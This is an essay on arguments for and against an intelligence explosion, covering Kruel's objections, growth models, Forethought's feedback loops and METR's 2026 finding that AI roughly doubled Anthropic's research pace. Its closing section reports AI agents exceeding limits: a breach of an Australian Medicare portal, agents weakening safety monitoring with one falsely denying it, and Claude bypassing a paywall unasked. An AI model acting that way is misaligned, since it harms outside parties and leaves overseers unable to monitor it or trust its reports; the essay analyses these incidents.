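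Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord later strengthened the case that civilizations are rare in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). Estimates of the number of civilizations usually multiply a string of factors, such as the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. Using a single best guess for each factor hides uncertainty that spans many orders of magnitude. For example, if there are $10^{22}$ suitable planets, and the chance that a civilization arises on each is equally likely to be one in a million or one in $10^{30}$, the average number of civilizations is $5 \times 10^{15}$, but there is about a 50% chance that there are none. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used realistic ranges for the factors and found a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. *SSC Journal Club* (2018), a post about their paper on the blog Slate Star Codex, concludes that "there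 aren't very many aliens" and that the paradox no longer needs exotic explanations. Kruel's argument depends heavily on his assumption that life on Earth is nothing special.

### Several routes to one outcome

The dispute over conjunctive and disjunctive claims continued in the comments on *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* One reader called the choice a false dichotomy, because any such claim can logically be written in either form. So the form alone doesn't determine how likely an intelligence explosion is.

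The overall chance of disaster depends on how the routes are related. If three independent routes each have a 17% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.83^3$, or about 43%. If all three instead need the same condition, which has a 20% chance of being met, and each then has an 85% chance of leading to disaster, each route still has a 17% chance overall, but the chance of disaster is about 20%. This supports Kruel's point about shared conditions, but the overall chance is low only if the shared condition is unlikely.

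A reader complained that Kruel had left open the possibility that the risk was small without arguing that it was. The reader spent ten minutes listing four conditions and gave each of the first three a probability of at least 98%. The fourth was the problem that the institute was trying to solve. Even if the first three are independent, the probability that all of them hold is at least 94%. The reader's figures are as unsupported as the institute's, but they show that requiring several conditions doesn't lower the overall probability much if nearly all of them are very likely.

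Another commenter rejected Kruel's division between evidence and mere argument, saying that if he doubted human-built AI would improve itself recursively, he should state a low probability for it, perhaps 5%. Others denied that Pascal's Mugging was the right comparison. They argued that a plan with a 20% chance of being right is an ordinary gamble, and that an agent whose values have an upper limit can refuse the mugger on principle rather than on a gut feeling. These are good answers to Kruel's general complaint about reasoning under uncertainty, but they don't help a donor who has no idea whether the right figure is 20% or a tiny fraction of that.

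### Computers and hard problems

JoshuaZ gave Kruel a technical reason to expect diminishing returns from self-improvement. An AI that redesigns its hardware and software must lay out circuits and manage memory, and these tasks involve versions of NP-hard problems. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists think there is none. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. If each added item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

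JoshuaZ acknowledged limits to this argument. The theory describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, but the work may be manageable at the sizes that matter in practice. Typical cases may also be much easier than the worst ones, and real designs may have regular features that a program can exploit. Quantum computers might help as well. JoshuaZ also admitted to probably being biased toward thinking that problems close to their own field were relevant.

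Other readers pointed out that an AI could keep improving by solving the many easier problems, and that hardware and software had already advanced quickly despite these obstacles. This is the best reply, because engineers rarely need a perfect layout, only a better one than they have. The difficulty of finding perfect solutions therefore doesn't set a firm limit on self-improvement, but it does give a concrete reason for Kruel's suspicion that each further gain might be harder to achieve.

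### When better designers slow down

Antigonus found a gap in the usual argument for an intelligence explosion. Let $f(x,y)$ be how hard it is for a mind at level $x$ to build one at level $y$, measured perhaps by the expected time. People expect a smarter mind to build any given design faster, so $f(x,y)$ falls as $x$ rises and $y$ stays fixed. But an explosion requires $f(x,x+1)$, the time a mind needs to build one a level above itself, to fall quickly as $x$ rises.

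The two can come apart, as antigonus showed with the formula $f(x,y)=e^{y^2-x^2}$. If the times are in hours, it gives these results:

| Builder's level | Hours to build a level-4 mind | Hours to build the next level up |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3,269,017 | 20 |
| 2 | 162,755 | 148 |
| 3 | 1,097 | 1,097 |

A level-3 mind is almost 3,000 times as fast as a level-1 mind at building level 4. But the difficulty of the next task grows even faster than the designers' ability, so each step takes more than seven times as long as the one before.

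Nobody has evidence that real AI follows this formula, and antigonus didn't suggest that it does. The example illustrates a common error, which is to assume that a mind that gets better at building things less intelligent than itself also gets better at building its superior. The philosopher David Chalmers had noted that raising someone from average intelligence to Alan Turing's level adds the ability to design a basic computer. But a basic computer is less intelligent than Turing, and building such things may get easier even as building a superior gets harder.

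LessWrong member jacob_cannell replied that hardware alone could produce an intelligence explosion, because human-level AIs could run a million times faster and in trillions of copies without any better design. A single speedup like this would greatly shorten the times in the table, but each step would still take seven times as long as the last unless further speedups arrived quickly enough.

Yudkowsky addressed the question at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He conceded that nobody had formally modeled how smarter agents would produce still smarter ones, and quoted Sandberg's remark that this gap "might be the most important and hardest problem to crack." He framed the central question as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which are much the same as the returns to intelligence. He then considered what human evolution, the history of computer hardware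 and the progress of chess programs suggest about the answer.

Human evolution is the most important evidence here. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection produced human intelligence without running into sharply diminishing returns, even though selection itself did not get any smarter. In antigonus's terms, the builder stayed the same and the next level still didn't take much longer to reach. A builder that improved at every step should therefore speed up. This is a real answer, and the formula in the table would not fit such a history. But the steps that are hard for evolution may not be the ones that are hard for engineers, and antigonus had already warned that the human brain might be close to a local peak, beyond which more changes of the same kind bring little improvement.

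Yudkowsky also responded to Kruel's favorite idea, that unknown unknowns would be obstacles to the AI, by treating them as dangers to everyone else. According to *New report*, the post announcing the work, they become more likely to matter in an intelligence explosion, because a mind smarter than people would seek out and exploit the gaps in their knowledge. The report ended with open problems and a proposal that each side state its growth curves precisely enough that historical evidence could refute them. This was close to what Kruel had asked for in 2010, but the report still gave no settled probability.

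In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord studies the most extreme kind of explosion, in which growth would reach every possible level before some fixed date. This requires the time per round of improvement to shrink toward zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit before that date. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on take two years in total, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough, so their total grows without limit.

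Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. But even with rounds of fixed length, capability could grow faster than any exponential if the gain per round rose quickly enough. He also shows that a steady rise in a chess program's Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, is an exponential rise in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether $f(x,x+1)$ falls therefore depends partly on what counts as one level, and there is no agreed scale for minds far above the human range.

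### Reception and interviews

Readers received Kruel's post more warmly than his complaints about the institute might suggest. One reader wanted it moved to LessWrong's more prominent section and found its arguments "kinda weak and speculative," though less so than those on the other side. A much later commenter criticized the post for "fake ignorance," saying it presented questions as open when rough answers were available.

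Muehlhauser started the page of criticisms and invited readers to add to it. He printed a reply beneath each objection, and many of the objections were short quotations from public figures. Antigonus thought the page read like "singularity apologetics." Stuart Armstrong joked that Muehlhauser should have called it "Criticisms of Criticisms of intelligence explosion." Giles suggested writing the strongest case against the idea first and keeping the replies elsewhere until the page was more developed. One reader replied to Kruel's boast about his own posts that it wasn't a very bold claim, and Muehlhauser agreed, though he was still adding new objections.

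Most of the AI researchers Kruel interviewed, in a series that ran until 2013, were skeptical of risks from AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, disagreed, calling AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Kruel later quoted Legg on diminishing returns to support his own case.

Such a survey probably can't settle much. Researchers know better than most people how hard their own programs are to build, but in 2011 none of them had seen a human-level AI improve itself, and many had probably given the question little thought. Kruel had written, in the post on conjunctive and disjunctive events, that "Nobody is an expert when it comes to intelligence." If that is right, the majority's skepticism and Legg's worry are both weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. The interviews do show that the institute could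 not claim that the field agreed with it.

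## What later evidence says about the disputed points

Much of the dispute can now be checked against events. In 2011 neither side could point to a machine that did much of what they were arguing about. By late 2026 AI systems were proving famous conjectures and helping to design their own successors, and some had overstepped the limits their developers set.

### Chess and a new proof

Kruel had asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone. Six years later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had done so. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games, opening theory or values for the pieces. It learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. A neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical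 settings, estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search used those estimates to look ahead, and the network learned from the search results and the outcome of each game. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, on about 5,000 specialized chips. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, though it examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. Some chess programmers complained that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In 2018 DeepMind published a longer match, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

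That settles the question Kruel asked, but not his broader claim that a mind learns at the pace of the world. AlphaZero's 44 million training games would take about 5,000 years at an hour per game. It could play them faster because a computer can simulate chess perfectly, but nobody can simulate a stranger in a bar that way. Language models later avoided much of the waiting by learning from text in which people had already recorded a great deal of their experience.

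Kruel's claim about novelty was harder to test, because he meant discoveries that nobody knows to look for. The best evidence comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

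Kruel could reply that the conjecture was already famous, so the AI had a clear goal. But the form of the proof was unknown, even to specialists. An AI trying to improve its own design also has a clear goal and lacks only the means, so it doesn't need to stumble on a question that nobody has thought to ask. The proof is therefore strong evidence against "dumb luck" as a barrier to self-improvement. It is weaker evidence about how much effort each further discovery takes, which was the more important part of Kruel's case.

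### Harder ideas and more researchers

Kruel suspected that each gain is harder to achieve than the last, and the philosopher David Thorstad has since defended that view in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes only the claim that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thinks a claim that strong needs strong evidence, because fast growth often stops. For example, a 1960 model projected an infinite world population by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

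Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and nobody puts them back. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years, but the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. In a working paper of the same title, Thorstad (2022) argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research. He adds that one slow step can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster.

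The figures for chips are also used to argue for an intelligence explosion. Over the 43 years, research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with roughly five doublings of capacity. Ideas did get harder to find, but if the chips had been doing the research themselves, their capacity would have grown more than fast enough to supply the extra effort.

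This comparison is central to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill divide self-improvement into three feedback loops. AI can write better AI software, design better chips, or (with robots) build more chips. Each loop has its own delays. Their estimates, which they call very rough, also set aside obstacles such as regulation and war:

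| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room for growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | $10^{12}$-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | $10^{6}$-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | $10^{5}$-fold |

"Effective" computing power counts software that gets the same result from half the computation as equivalent to twice the hardware.

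For software, Forethought cites an estimate that each doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If a doubling of effort yields $d$ doublings of efficiency, each new doubling of efficiency needs $2^{1/d}$ times as much research as the one before. But AIs that have become twice as efficient can do twice as much research on the same computers, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of $2^{1/d}/2$. At $d = 1.2$, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. At $d = 0.4$, it takes almost three times as long, and progress soon becomes very slow. The range includes both the slowing progress Kruel expected and the accelerating progress Yudkowsky expected, which is why Forethought's probability for software is only about 50%.

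Economists' models of such loops often use one equation, which Ord examines in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $A$ is the AI's capability, $dA/dt$ is how fast it is rising, $k$ is a constant, and $r$ measures how strongly present capability feeds further improvement. If $r$ is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If $r$ is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If $r$ is above 1, doubling the capability more than doubles the speed of improvement, and the curve becomes vertical on a definite date. The estimate of 1.2 corresponds to an $r$ of about 1.17, just above 1. If the first doubling took six months, the curve would become vertical after about four and a half years.

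Ord doesn't believe that last step, since it would need rounds of improvement to become arbitrarily short. He finds it plausible that progress would instead climb from its human-driven pace to a much faster one as AI took over the research, continue exponentially at that pace, and finally level off at some limit. This would still be an intelligence explosion, but its speed would be limited.

Ord also doubts that measurement can settle whether growth becomes vertical, because that depends on the whole future relationship between capability and speed, and the data covers only part of it. Suppose an AI's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This would look like runaway growth, but if the pattern continued, the curve would never become vertical. A measured $r$ above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, and below 1 some evidence against, but Ord thinks neither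 is close to decisive.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

Until recently, nobody outside the AI companies had much data on how far AI was speeding up the companies' own research. That changed with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examine its internal data on this. The work lasted over eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

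METR's main public measure was an index that Anthropic uses to track its models' results across many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It is uncertain how far this applies to messier work.

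METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, progress without AI's help would now be running at about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause, but it thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. Progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI, a research group, found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability from 2023 onward, apparently due to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Part of METR's doubling may also reflect a slow start to the period it used for comparison.

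The weakest point is that much of the evidence is not public. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR said it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Thorstad and Kruel would ask about bottlenecks and diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers therefore have to trust METR, and they have some reason to, because it took no payment from Anthropic and openly criticized the redactions.

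Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked out how much help a doubling would require in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on both the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its software. Only the software side had sped up, so software discoveries would have to come perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Those discoveries require both researchers and computers to run experiments. If the two matter equally and the computers stay the same, software progress is proportional to the square root of research labor, so two to three times the progress would need four to nine times the labor.

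Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that it now amounts to about ten times the labor that Anthropic's researchers could supply alone. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times.

Kruel could find support in this arithmetic, since a tenfold increase in research labor has produced only a twofold increase in progress. Much of the gap comes from harder ideas and the limited supply of computers. Yet AI supplied the extra labor, and Cotra argues that better models could supply still more. She says that naively extrapolating the compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that AI's help keeps growing faster than the problems get harder, which one good year can't establish, for the reason Ord gives.

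The doubling is not yet an intelligence explosion, which would require the improvements that AI makes to keep increasing the rate of improvement over many rounds. People also still do essential parts of the work. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". The assessment does undermine Kruel's suggestion that improving an AI might not be worth the resources an AI would have to spend on it, since at Anthropic it evidently is.

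A steady speed-up in AI research could be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. Ord observes that if research ran ten times as fast as people could manage alone, each year would bring a decade of progress, even if the curve kept its ordinary shape. Safety research and public institutions would have to keep up. The present pace is well short of that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

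### Hardware in the open

The AI in Kruel's post had to obtain more hardware by deception before it was intelligent enough to deceive anyone. Real companies removed this problem by buying the hardware themselves. Anthropic wants its models to help improve its next models, so it gives them the computing power to do so, and they don't need a front company or deception to get it. Kruel's analogy of scientists in ancient Rome and the commenter's example of a heavily indebted AI both left out the possibility that people would want the AI to succeed and would pay for the resources it needed.

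METR's finding that progress sped up without faster growth in training compute also weakens the premise that self-improvement would have to wait for more machines. Still, the software loop has a limit, and once AI reaches it, Kruel's point about the human economy applies again, because better chips take many months to reach production and new factories take years. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, the software loop produces a short burst of progress, and further progress then has to wait for industry. In another, a larger burst produces technology good enough to shorten the industrial delays, so there is no noticeable pause.

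Kruel was right that AI would not arrive overnight. It improved over years, in public, through many products that people could use and criticize. But he wrongly expected engineers to refine expert systems and then struggle to combine them, a difficulty he thought would keep progress slow. Instead, developers trained single models on enormous amounts of varied data, and the same model came to translate, write programs and help with research.

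AI's gradual arrival did give people time to learn from small mistakes, as Kruel had hoped. But Ord warns that if AI takes over more of the research, each new model could be a bigger jump from the last, leaving less chance to learn from systems of intermediate power.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a different reason to expect a gradual transition. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organizations change slowly, and that this will influence the pace of AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended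 tasks. They want institutions to reform and societies to become more resilient.

This is a better argument for a slow transition than most of those in Kruel's post, because it doesn't depend on AI being weak. A hospital may take years to change how it works even if an excellent diagnostic program is available tomorrow. The gap between kinds of task also fits the evidence from Anthropic, since METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. But institutions slow AI least inside the companies that make it. Forethought expects AI research to be among the first work that AI takes over, partly because developers control their own workflows and can generate the data they need. Progress might then be very fast in a few laboratories while adoption is slow elsewhere, and slow adoption would offer little protection from an AI that acted without waiting to be adopted.

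### When limits fail

Kruel thought that a dangerous AI would need designers who forgot to limit its goals. Developers in 2026 did limit their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers). They gave the agents bounded jobs, set rules about what they could access or change, and used other systems to monitor them. The agents still sometimes exceeded these limits.

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. OpenAI later described two cases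 in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing it. The company said this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Bot Mutiny also includes a report that Anthropic's Claude got past a paywall to collect total vote counts from the state of Georgia for an internal statistics project. Nobody had asked it to do that, and it did not touch individual voters' records.

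These incidents weaken Kruel's argument that sensible limits would make most AIs harmless. Even an AI with a modest task can overstep if it treats a restriction as an obstacle to finishing that task. Muehlhauser and Salamon had made a similar, more general argument that even harmless-looking goals would give an AI reasons to gather resources and resist interference. The case of the weakened monitoring closely resembles what they described, but without a satisfying explanation of it, nobody can say whether the agents were pursuing either of those aims.

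However, none of the incidents involved a paperclip maximizer. The agents had ordinary assignments, and nothing in these accounts suggests that any of them wanted to acquire resources without end. The incidents therefore don't refute Kruel's doubt that anyone would build a machine that did. The 19 cases also don't show how often agents overstep, because there is no count of the tasks they completed properly, and a company will find more misbehavior if it looks harder for it.

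The Medicare breach and the weakened monitoring are mistakes of roughly the size Kruel hoped people would learn from. Developers can learn from such mistakes only if they notice them in time and understand why they happened. OpenAI did not yet understand what caused the monitoring cases.
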